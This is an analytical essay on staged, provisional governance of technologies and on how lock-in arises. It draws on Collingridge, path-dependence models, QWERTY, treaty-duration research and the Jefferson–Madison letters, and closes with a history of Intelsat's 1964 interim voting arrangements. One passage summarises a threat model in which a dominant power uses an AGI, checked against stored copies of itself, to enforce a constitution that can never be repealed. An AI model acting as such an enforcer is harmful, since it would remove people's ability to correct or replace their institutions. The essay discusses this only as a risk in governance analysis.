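# Do staged, reversible arrangements for governing powerful technologies avoid lock-in?

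## Provisional and definitive settlements, and how lock-in arises

Governments can settle the rules for a new technology provisionally or definitively. A provisional settlement provides in its own text for its expiry, review or renegotiation. A definitive settlement has no such provision. Its makers intend it to last indefinitely, and it changes only through ordinary amendment, repeal or withdrawal. Provisional settlements often form part of a staged regime, a set of rules that apply in steps, with each later step depending on a date, a review or a condition. The usual argument for a provisional settlement is that it keeps later choices open. It is hard to tell in advance whether it will, because people keep building, learning and investing while the provisional rule is in force, and its expiry does not undo what they have done.

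Suppose that a parliament licenses one company to build a national telephone network under a law that expires after ten years. When the law lapses, the parliament may write another. But by then the company employs most of the engineers who understand the network, its staff sit on the committees that set technical standards, and the ministry depends on its figures. The technology has also spread, with cables in the ground and millions of handsets that work with no other system. Lock-in is a state in which changing course has become impossible or so burdensome that nobody will choose it. It can affect the law, the distribution of power among those who run the arrangement, or the technology, without affecting the other two. Here the parliament keeps its full legal freedom but may still have only one practical option. Anyone who calls an arrangement reversible therefore needs to specify what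 someone could reverse, and at whose expense.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, gave this problem of timing its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy (1996) retells his example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the trouble with leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Later generations saw these effects clearly but found change very difficult.

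Controlling a technology late is hard because it requires both re-engineering and overcoming opposition. Collingridge stressed entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, emphasizes the constituencies that gather around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

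Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help much, because early on people decide in ignorance, without even a reliable list of what might happen. He advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to fix. Genus and Stirling list the signs he used to recognise technologies that are hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power was one of his cases. His advice resembles provisional rule-making, but it concerns the design of the technology at least as much as the law around it, since a nuclear power station is hard to correct even if its licence lasts only five years.

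Croy objects that staying correctable costs money, and that the ignorance that makes flexibility attractive also prevents developers from working out how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for exhaust fumes, since nobody foresaw the problem. The mistakes they eventually find may also be trivial. And every decision closes some options and opens others, so counting options is no use without some idea of which ones people will want. Croy concludes that developers should keep some correctable options among those they pursue, and that many technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The objection seems right as a criticism of any blanket rule. It applies less to legal clauses, because an expiry date costs little to write, although it may deter a good deal of investment.

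### Path dependence and the urn

The dilemma describes control becoming harder over time without explaining why. The most common explanation is path dependence, in which early events shape which later outcomes are likely or feasible. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, warns that the phrase can mean little more than "history matters". He limits it to processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely because the benefits of staying grow relative to those of switching.

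The standard illustration is the Pólya urn. Put one red ball and one black ball in an urn. Draw one at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. The first draw is an even chance. If it comes up red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. Another red makes it three to one, and the chance rises to 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have a probability of

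1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4,

which is twice the 1/8 that a fair coin gives for three heads. A mixed run such as red, red, black has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Two reds and a black can come in three orders, each with that same probability, so together they also make 1/4. By symmetry the remaining outcomes, one red or none, have a probability of 1/4 each. The pattern continues however long the drawing goes on: an urn that is nearly all red is as probable as one that is evenly split. With a coin, early luck washes out. Here it feeds into every later draw.

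The share of red balls in each urn nevertheless settles down. The first red ball moves it from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, half of them red, one more red moves the share by about half a percentage point. In the long run, an urn whose first draw was red ends with a red majority three times in four, and one whose first three draws were red does so fifteen times in sixteen. Pierson, following the economist W. Brian Arthur, concludes that a technology subsidy of a given size is more likely to change the outcome if it comes early. The urn illustrates one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to change as it becomes established.

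Both colours normally survive in the simple urn, so it understates how complete lock-in can be. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, relies on a generalised version with stronger feedback, in which the share of one colour approaches 100% with probability one, though nobody can predict which. One such rule makes the chance of each colour proportional to the square of the number of balls of that colour. With two reds and one black, the chance of red is then 4/5 instead of 2/3, and with three reds and one black it is 9/10 instead of 3/4. Whether an early lead brings a lasting share or complete dominance depends on the strength of the feedback, which has to be established from evidence for any real technology.

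### Where increasing returns come from

David took his evidence from the typewriter. The QWERTY layout grew out of attempts to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming, and Remington acquired the right to manufacture that machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors soon offered designs that did not jam and keyboards with a more sensible order. Still, by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

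David's explanation starts with touch typing, which used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from its beginnings in the late 1880s. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout, and typists preferred to learn the layout that most offices had. David calls this technical interrelatedness. It produced economies of scale, because the whole system became cheaper per user as QWERTY spread. Investment in training was also nearly irreversible, because retraining a typist was expensive. Manufacturers, by contrast, could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. QWERTY became the standard without any law requiring it, so there was no legal rule whose expiry could have ended its use.

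Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, generalised the point with a model in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Chance events can steer such an economy onto a path that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily shift. Pierson sets out the four sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified:

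- large set-up costs, which reward sticking with one option;
- learning, as users get better at what they already use;
- coordination effects, the gain from using what others use;
- adaptive expectations, where people back the option they expect to win and so help it to win.

If companies expect a legislature to renew a temporary law, they will invest as though it were permanent, and their investment then becomes an argument for renewing it.

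Pierson's own argument is that politics is more prone to these effects than markets are. Political groups are hard to start and tend to last once they exist. He cites Theda Skocpol's count of very large American voluntary associations, those that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the forty founded before 1900, ten were still above that mark about a century or more after their founding. People also acquire skills and connections that suit the institutions they live under. Information is poor, because politics has nothing like a price to show when a policy is failing, and people tend to filter out news that conflicts with their beliefs.

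Another of his sources has no equivalent in Arthur's list. Those who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their favour, widening a modest early advantage. An interim body that helps draft the terms of its permanent successor would be a clear example, and the expiry of the interim text would not prevent this.

Governments also correct mistakes more slowly than businesses do, because a badly designed agency rarely has competitors that could take its customers. Today's politicians bear the switching costs, while the benefits go to their successors. In 1981, for example, Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, reportedly declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Designers also often make rules hard to change on purpose, to bind their rivals or to make a promise believable. Pierson allows that a government can sometimes move everybody at once,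 as the British government did with metric units, but he notes that switching costs were fairly low in that case.

### Does persistence prove a mistake?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) object that much of this literature treats the fact that a choice lasted as evidence that it was wrong. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* uses the contest between the VHS and Beta formats for home video recorders to distinguish three possibilities. In the first, the formats were equally good and chance picked one, so the choice lasted but did no harm. In the second, Beta later proved better in ways that no buyer could have known at the time. They consider this outcome regrettable but not inefficient, because nobody could have done better with the information available. In the third, buyers had the means to know that Beta was better and could feasibly have coordinated on it, but failed to.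 Liebowitz and Margolis count only this avoidable error as a market failure, and they think it requires assumptions that rarely hold, since people who can see a gain have a reason to organise themselves to get it.

Liebowitz and Margolis deny that Beta was superior, and they dispute the typewriter story. David had repeated a claim, based on US Navy experiments in the 1940s, that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis regard the QWERTY case as highly problematic, which weakens it as proof that an inferior standard won. The mechanism David describes does not depend on the winning standard being inferior.

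Pierson replies that their remedies work in markets but not in politics, where nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for one. He also holds that unavoidable errors matter a great deal for explaining how a society got where it is. But he concedes that for policy purposes it is probably fair to ask whether an error was avoidable. That question is important for judging provisional settlements, because a temporary law that legislators renew again and again may simply be a good law. To show harmful lock-in, one would need to identify a better alternative that people knew about and could have adopted at the time of renewal, and explain what stopped them.

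Collingridge's motor car is an example of a choice whose regrettable results nobody could have foreseen. Liebowitz and Margolis find no inefficiency in such cases, but option value, the gain from being able to decide later with better information, ought to be largest in them, provided that switching is still affordable when the information arrives.

### Five instruments and their defaults

Drafters who want to leave a question open have five main instruments. These differ most in their default at expiry, which is the arrangement that applies if the deadline passes without agreement.

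| Instrument | What the text provides | Default at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law ends on a set date unless legislators renew it | The law lapses; older law applies again, or no rule does |
| Review clause | Officials must reassess the law, which stays in force meanwhile | The law continues unchanged, whatever the review found |
| Interim agreement with a duty to renegotiate | The parties apply temporary terms and undertake to negotiate lasting ones | Depends on the text: the temporary terms run on until the parties agree, or they end on a date with nothing to replace them |
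| Moratorium | A temporary ban on an activity, or on regulating it | A ban with an end date lifts, and the activity or the regulating may resume; a ban without one continues until somebody lifts it |
| Trigger | A rule starts, stops or tightens once a stated condition holds | There is usually no deadline; the existing rule stays until the condition holds and the responsible body confirms it |

The default matters because stalemate is common. If two chambers must agree to change a law, and one wants to keep it while the other wants to end it, the law expires under a sunset clause but survives under a review clause, even though the votes are the same. The vetoes that Pierson describes as protecting the status quo therefore protect whatever default the drafters chose, and those who benefit from it do not need to act.

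An interim agreement can oblige the parties to negotiate a permanent one, but not to reach it. If the temporary terms continue in the meantime, the party they favour has little reason to hurry. Any interim agreement faces this difficulty, including the one that set up the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964. The effect of a moratorium's expiry depends on what was banned, since the end of a ban on an activity lets the activity go ahead, while the end of a ban on regulation gives regulators their powers back. Where a set condition triggers action, the parties argue about whether the condition has been met rather than whether to act, which gives considerable power to whoever measures it.

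Artificial intelligence provides a current example of a trigger, but some terms need defining first. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as new ones appear. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers don't choose the weights by hand but train the model, which means running it on large amounts of data while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the results. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on computers they control and give customers remote access, while others publish them, producing what are called open-weight models. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.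 Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, and a developer can estimate before training begins whether a planned model will cross it.

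## The arguments for settling provisionally and for settling for good

### Option value and its price

The main argument for settling provisionally is option value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the idea in 1974 for irreversible decisions. Someone who expects to learn more later should be warier of such a decision than its expected result alone would suggest.

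Flexibility has a price, and a simple calculation with invented figures shows when it is worth paying. Let q be the chance that the first rule proves wrong, L the loss from keeping a wrong rule, r the chance that revision is still possible when the error shows, and k the cost of being provisional, such as extra negotiations and the investment that nervous companies hold back. A definitive rule that nobody can change carries an expected loss of q × L. A provisional rule costs k for certain, and the loss L follows only if the rule is wrong and revision has become impossible, so its expected loss is k + q × (1 − r) × L. The provisional rule does better when

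r × q × L > k.

The left-hand side is the option value. If q is 0.4 and L is 100, then q × L is 40, and the provisional rule is better when r exceeds k/40. That threshold is 0.125 if k is 5 and 0.5 if k is 20. So a government with serious doubts about its first rule can still do better to settle for good if it is unlikely to be able to act on what it learns.

For revision to happen, somebody has to notice the error before the review, an alternative has to be affordable by then, and the people with votes have to agree on it. If the chances of these are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, each given the ones before it, r is about 0.34, which is enough when k is 5 but not when it is 20. An expiry date mostly makes agreement more likely. Suppose it made agreement certain, but the technology had spread so far that the chance of an affordable alternative was only 0.1. Then r would be 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08, too low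 even when k is 5.

The formula overstates the advantage of provisional rules in two ways. First, legislatures repeal laws and states leave treaties, but the formula assumes that nobody can change a definitive rule. Where a definitive rule can be changed, r should stand for the extra chance of revision gained by making the rule provisional. Second, the formula assumes that a rule which turns out to be right will survive its review. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison disagreed about both points in 1789 and 1790.

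### Bargaining over less

A provisional settlement may also be easier to reach, because the parties are bargaining over less. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats cooperation between states as two linked stages, in which they first bargain over a deal and then have to enforce it. He models enforcement as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating in any single round but both do better over time if neither cheats. Earlier theorists had argued that a long "shadow of the future" makes cooperation more likely, because parties who expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose by cheating. Fearon accepts that a long shadow may help enforcement, but points out that it also gives states a reason to bargain harder and delay, since they will live with the terms for longer.

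Suppose better terms would bring a state 1 extra unit of benefit a year, but it would lose 8 units in cooperation by holding out for them. Under a twenty-year agreement, the better terms are worth 20 units, so holding out is worthwhile if the other side gives way more than 40% of the time. Under a five-year agreement, they are worth only 5 units, so holding out is never worthwhile.

Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested whether limiting an agreement's duration speeds up negotiation, using a random sample of international agreements. Agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed term or a short expected life. They conclude that negotiators face a choice between a faster deal and a potentially more durable one. However, treaty lengths were not randomly assigned, so some of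 the difference could arise because subjects that are easy to negotiate also suit short terms.

States often choose fixed terms. In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) examines a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security between 1925 and 2004. The typical agreement in the sample has a fixed term, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones.

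Her explanation is uncertainty. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that the parties faced high uncertainty in about 60% of the sample, meaning that later events could substantially change who gained from the agreement or that nobody could tell how it would work in practice. Different people coded the problems the states faced and the terms they wrote, which reduces the risk that knowing one influenced the coding of the other. An earlier test, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), found that states use fixed terms more where uncertainty is greater and where they are more averse to risk, and less where such terms are more burdensome.

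Koremenos (2001) set out the reasoning in a formal model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. States that are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains sign up for a limited period, watch what happens and then renegotiate. Noise weakens the case for this approach. If a country's economy grows slowly after it signs, its government may be unable to tell whether the agreement or something else is to blame, and so it learns little from the trial period. A short trial of a rule for a fast-changing technology could easily run into this problem.

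The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is Koremenos's clearest example of a fixed term that worked. It set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices, and the quotas also determined how many votes each exporter had. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their dominant shares in place, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Koremenos argues that they could never have settled this dispute without a fixed term and a provision for renegotiation. The parties changed the distribution of quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the 1962 agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 one. She also thinks that the United States, which joined to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, would probably have refused an agreement without an end date.

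A dominant party can lose ground at renewal, as Brazil did when its share of the coffee quota was lowered. But that change only required a new number in a text, and nobody had to replace a technical system that the whole trade relied on. Where early terms shape what people build, the parties may reasonably expect the first deal to influence all the later ones, which gives them nearly as much reason to fight over a five-year agreement as over a permanent one. The bargaining argument therefore works best where the parties believe they will really be able to reopen the terms, and a government cannot count on it merely because the text contains an expiry date.

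### Jefferson's nineteen years and Madison's reply

Jefferson argued for expiry on the grounds of consent rather than learning. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, he asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. His premise was that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning they may use it and enjoy its produce but cannot dispose of it after their deaths. He argued that if the dead could load the land with obligations, it would belong to them instead.

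To find how long a generation could bind itself, Jefferson turned to mortality tables compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society in which the same number of people are born every year and die at the ages in the tables, so the number of adults over 21 stays constant. Half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years, and people who have come of age since then will have replaced them. After 19 years, those who were adults when a law passed are no longer a majority.

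Jefferson applied the limit to public debt before extending it to all laws. He imagined that two French kings had borrowed so much from lenders in Genoa that the interest equalled the whole rental income of France, and he denied that the living French would have to give up their country to pay the debt. By the same reasoning, he argued, every constitution and law expires after nineteen years, and enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

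Jefferson anticipated the objection that each generation is free anyway, because it can repeal what it dislikes. He thought this would be true only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery and private interests lead representatives astray. A law that stays in force until it is repealed can therefore outlive its support, whereas a law with a time limit needs fresh approval to continue. In terms of the formula above, he is claiming that an expiry date raises r considerably, even where repeal is legally possible.

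In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of 4 February 1790, Madison called Jefferson's idea a great one but thought it unworkable as a general rule. He considered constitutions, debts and ordinary laws separately. He argued that a constitution that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect that people give to old institutions. Each revision might create factions that would not otherwise exist, and if the people failed to act in time, the country could be left with no government.

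On debts, Madison disputed the principle itself. He wrote that the living have a claim to the earth only in its natural state and owe something for the improvements the dead have made. Some debts, such as those a nation takes on to repel a conquest, also benefit people not yet born, and nineteen years might be too short to repay them. He argued that fairness requires only that the burdens passed down not exceed the benefits.

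Jefferson wanted laws to expire because bad laws survive when legislators cannot agree to repeal them. Madison objected on practical grounds that the same disagreements would make ordinary laws difficult to renew, so good laws could lapse too. Most property rights depend on such laws. If they all lapsed together, people who wanted the old rights back would fight people who wanted to redraw them.

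As a rough illustration, suppose three bodies must each approve a renewal, and each independently approves a good rule nine times in ten. All three approve it 73% of the time, so it lapses 27% of the time. In the earlier example, the first rule had a 0.6 chance of being right. If losing a good rule also counts as a loss of 100, the risk of an accidental lapse adds 0.6 × 0.27 × 100, or about 16, to the expected loss from settling provisionally. With k at 5, r now has to exceed about 0.53 instead of 0.125.

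A review clause removes that danger but brings back the obstacles to repeal that worried Jefferson. The choice between expiry and review should depend on whether losing a good rule or keeping a bad one would do more damage. If losing a safety rule could cause a disaster within weeks, drafters have good reason to keep it in force by default. An emergency power that a government could abuse for decades is a better candidate for automatic expiry.

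Madison's alternative was tacit assent, the idea that people accept existing laws if they do not explicitly object to them. Without it, he argued, people born into a society would not be bound by majority decisions when they reached adulthood, and every law would need new consent each time someone came of age. He still thought Jefferson's principle useful in particular cases, and said he would be glad to see the United States adopt it as a general curb on imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on later generations, though he had little hope of this.

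### Investment and enforcement under an end date

Madison also predicted that property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and that people would work less steadily without permanent laws. The same worry applies to investment in technology. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and earns 12 a year, ignoring interest. A company with a ten-year licence expects to earn 120, so it builds the plant. If only seven years remain, it expects to earn 84 and will wait unless it trusts the government to renew the licence.

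Time limits need not have this effect. *Contracting on Time* (2005), a working paper on contracts between two trading parties, finds that the parties can invest efficiently under a series of fixed-term contracts that they constantly renegotiate, or under an "evergreen" contract, which has no end date but lets either side leave after giving notice. In the example, a government could renew the ten-year licence every year, so that the company always has about ten years left. Or it could grant a licence with no end date and nine years' notice, which would guarantee the company 108.

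Either way, the government gives up some of its freedom to correct mistakes, since the plant will run for nine or ten years after the government decides that licensing was an error. A shorter notice period would let it change course sooner but would attract less investment. In a market with strong increasing returns, the government might prefer to discourage investors for a while, because the plants they build would later become a reason not to change the rule.

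An end date can also weaken enforcement, as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Suppose each side earns 3 a round while both cooperate. A side that cheats earns 5 once, after which trust collapses and both earn 1 a round. If p is the chance of another round, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − p) and cheating is worth 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating when p is at least 0.5. In a round that both sides know is the last, p is zero and both cheat. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

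Real agreements seldom unravel so completely, partly because the parties expect to negotiate a successor. The danger is greater for bans, because a party can use the last years of a temporary ban to prepare for its end. According to Koremenos, governments that wanted a permanent nuclear non-proliferation treaty made this argument in the 1960s, warning that a known end date would put states under pressure to get nuclear weapons by then. A permanent ban sets no such date, and it may also carry more moral weight, because a ban that comes up for renewal implies that the forbidden activity might become acceptable.

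Many scholars of international relations hold that states make their promises believable by restricting their own future choices. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko similarly argued that formal US treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements and therefore signal a stronger commitment. Koremenos replied that he had left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. For instance, the United States and Taiwan concluded four short-term agreements on surplus farm goods between 1957 and 1967, changing the commodities and amounts each time, so their cooperation outlasted any one agreement. A promise for a limited time can also be easier to believe, because the other parties can see that keeping it for that long is in the promiser's interest.

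She adds that states may accept an indefinite treaty because it requires little of them. The coffee agreements arguably required a bigger change in American behaviour than the open-ended convention against racial discrimination did. Her reply convincingly answers anyone who measures commitment by duration alone. It answers the worry about bans less well, because in her strongest examples the members wanted to keep trading and needed only to adjust the terms.

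### Who gains from a renewal date

Renewals also take time and money. In the calculation above, ten renewals over fifty years, each adding 2 to k, would alone bring k to 20, so r would have to exceed 0.5. Koremenos suggests that agreements between two states may be easier to replace than those among many, since negotiating generally costs more when there are more parties. A global technology agreement would be among the more expensive to negotiate.

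Renewal dates also give leverage to anyone whose consent is needed to renew. Suppose an arrangement is worth 50 to most of its members but only 1 to a small member with a veto. That member can threaten to let it lapse unless the others pay, risking 1 for a possible gain of up to 50. This makes it a spoiler, a party that can wreck an arrangement or demand payment for leaving it alone. Under a definitive settlement, it could still threaten to withdraw, but the agreement would usually stay in force among the others.

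Powerful parties can use the same tactic. Koremenos notes that the United States could promise more food aid, or threaten to end it, to pursue its foreign policy aims. So a series of short agreements may give the stronger side repeated chances to press the weaker one, even though weaker states often ask for a time limit to protect themselves. Which side benefits depends largely on which would suffer more if the arrangement lapsed.

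Drafters can reduce this leverage by allowing a majority to renew, or by letting the old terms continue until the parties agree on new ones. Majority renewal may deter states that fear being outvoted, including some that would join only if they had a veto. Automatic continuation favours the parties that did well under the old terms.

### Explicitly temporary commitments

The philosopher William MacAskill has revived Jefferson's proposal and applied it to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, he calls for "explicitly temporary commitments". Any major new law or institution would include a clause requiring reauthorisation after a set period, such as twenty years. He quotes Jefferson's letter in support and cites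 the satellite organisation Intelsat as a successful precedent.

MacAskill thinks such clauses are especially attractive where people do not yet know what a good decision would look like. His examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and possibly the governance of a project to build AGI. He says all the proposals in the essay need further research, and warns that many may be mistaken or even harmful.

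He worries that AGI could make commitments permanent in a way that no earlier technology could. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another of his essays, describes how a dominant power might do this. The power would train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control over the machines that do police and military work. It would store copies of the original AGI in several places and use them to check whether later versions still had the same goals. If this worked, nobody could repeal the constitution. The scenario depends on technical advances that may never come, but a reauthorisation clause written early would take little effort by comparison.

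MacAskill also suggests that a law could end after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. A law limited to twenty years of computation at today's rate could end much sooner than one limited to twenty years. If the rate doubled every year, the world would use 1 year's worth in the first year, then 2, 4 and 8, making 15 after four years, and would reach the limit early in the fifth. Such a clause keeps pace with the technology, but somebody has to measure the computation, and the parties may argue about the count.

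### Lock-in escape velocity

A reauthorisation clause helps only if renewal can still be refused. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process that could gradually remove that possibility. He imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to keep power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, and use the twenty to secure forty more. They never need a plan to rule for ever. Each period in power gives them the means to obtain a longer one, so the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent.

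The process does not require a dictator. At an interim agency's first review there might be a plausible replacement, but by the third there may be nobody else who can do the work. Pierson describes the same process in ordinary politics, where authority can be used to gain more authority. MacAskill claims that this accumulation of authority could continue without limit.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the rate at which an incumbent entrenches itself. If it faces a 50% chance of removal at every review, its chance of surviving ten reviews is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that each review it survives halves the chance of removal at the next, so that the chances run 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. Its chance of surviving for ever is

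1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …,

which comes to about 29%. The table compares these cases with one in which the chance of removal falls more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4, and so on.

| Reviews survived | Removal chance stays at 50% | Removal chance falls slowly (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 …) | Removal chance halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 30% |
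| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 29% |
| Without end | 0% | 0% | 29% |

In the middle column, the incumbent becomes harder to remove at every review, but somebody still removes it eventually. An incumbent has a chance of lasting forever only if its chance of removal shrinks so fast that the chances from all future reviews add up to a finite total. Halving the chance at each review meets this condition, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. The chances in the middle column shrink more slowly, and their sum grows without limit.

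If the chance of removal halves with each review, the incumbent rule has a 71% chance of being removed at some point, and 67 of those 71 percentage points fall in the first three reviews. Later reviews add only about 4 points, however long they continue. This is a reason to hold the first reviews soon, before the rule becomes indispensable. But as Collingridge's dilemma implies, early reviewers will also know the least about whether the rule is working.

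The original formula treats r as a single number, but escape velocity would make it fall from one review to the next. A provisional settlement might be well worth its drawbacks at the first review and useless by the fourth, even if its text stayed the same. Lock-in can also happen while change is still possible because, as MacAskill points out, the people in power may be able to change course but not want to. If the incumbents also decide on reauthorisation, the clause leaves that decision to the people least likely to refuse it. Giving the decision to an outside body would help, as long as the incumbents do not choose its members or supply all its information.

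MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, also describes a benign version of escape velocity, in which a short pause to reflect on a decision leads people to choose a longer pause. In a related example, delegates have one month to write a world constitution and may adopt a temporary one that lasts a year, then renegotiate, and so on. Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, objected that this could equally describe a world sliding into lock-in for longer and longer periods. We cannot tell from the length of the terms which description is right. That depends on whether people still had a workable alternative, as with any renewed law, and on whether they could have chosen it against the wishes of those in charge.

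## Satellite communications: the Intelsat agreements of 1964 and 1971

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. MacAskill cites it as a successful precedent for temporary commitments. Governments founded it in August 1964 under an interim agreement and agreed to negotiate a permanent one. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973 and reduced the powers of the United States, which had dominated the organisation until then. How much the interim arrangement contributed to this outcome depends on what the United States wanted from the early years and on what would have happened if the talks had failed.

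### Why both sides accepted interim terms

The United States had several reasons to hurry, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history written to support copying the organisation for AGI. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space in 1961, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success in a field where his country led. AT&T was also planning its own satellite network, which would mainly have served rich countries, while the government wanted to reach developing countries and win them over. There were also plans to greatly expand transatlantic cable capacity by 1966, which might have taken much of the satellites' business.

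In August 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other countries. The US government kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delay at the UN and developing countries to demand one vote each. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

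The two sides met in Rome in February 1964. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* gave the main aim as bringing in other nations without delaying Comsat's existing schedule. The delegates were to discuss the permanent arrangements only in general terms, because American thinking about them was not far advanced. In separate talks, the Americans told Soviet officials that a country which had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years, according to the department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. Governments signed the interim agreement on 20 August 1964.

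Interim terms suited both sides because both expected the American lead to shrink. Europe could hope for a stronger position in a few years. American negotiators expected to make promises about the permanent agreement in exchange for early control. They thought the most important decisions, above all which type of satellite to use, would come early, and that influence would matter less afterwards.

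Some invented numbers show how such a trade can benefit both sides. Suppose the United States values full control of the early years at 80 and of the later years at 20, while Europe values them at 30 and 70. If they share control equally throughout, each gets 50. If the United States controls the early years and Europe the later ones, they get 80 and 70. But Europe gets its 70 only if the handover happens, so the trade is better for Europe than an equal share only if the chance of a handover is above about 71% (50/70). Europe had little prospect of an equal share in 1964, however. If its best alternative was worth 20, a 29% chance of a handover was enough to make the trade better (20/70 is just under 29%).

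### Votes on the interim committee

*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) lists the founding members' quotas, which set each member's share of the costs, the ownership and the votes on the governing committee. The United States, represented by Comsat, had 61.0%. Fifteen European members had 30.5% between them, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%.

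All quotas shrank in proportion as new members joined, but countries outside the original list could receive no more than 17% in total. The American share could therefore fall from 61.0% to no lower than 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83). Forethought gives these two figures as 60.1% and 50.5%, which are inconsistent because 60.1 × 0.83 is 49.9, and that would have left the United States without a majority. The quotas in the treaty add up to exactly 100 with the American figure at 61.0.

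Most matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could carry them alone once there was a quorum. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. No coalition could reach that total without the United States, which gave it a veto. But the United States also needed partners for these decisions, and Canada, Australia and Japan together could supply only 8.5 of the 12.5 extra votes, so at least 4 had to come from Europe.

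If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 extra votes instead of 12.5. The three non-European allies held exactly 8.5, so a united Europe could delay these decisions for two months but not block them. The lower requirement applied to the choice of satellite type for the first global system, and to the budgets, contracts and launches for that system and the trial phase before it. Later phases kept the 12.5-vote requirement. The European veto was therefore weakest on the early decisions, which supports Forethought's account of what the United States cared about most.

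New members would also have changed the balance between the United States and Europe:

| Group | Votes at the start (%) | Votes if newcomers took their full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

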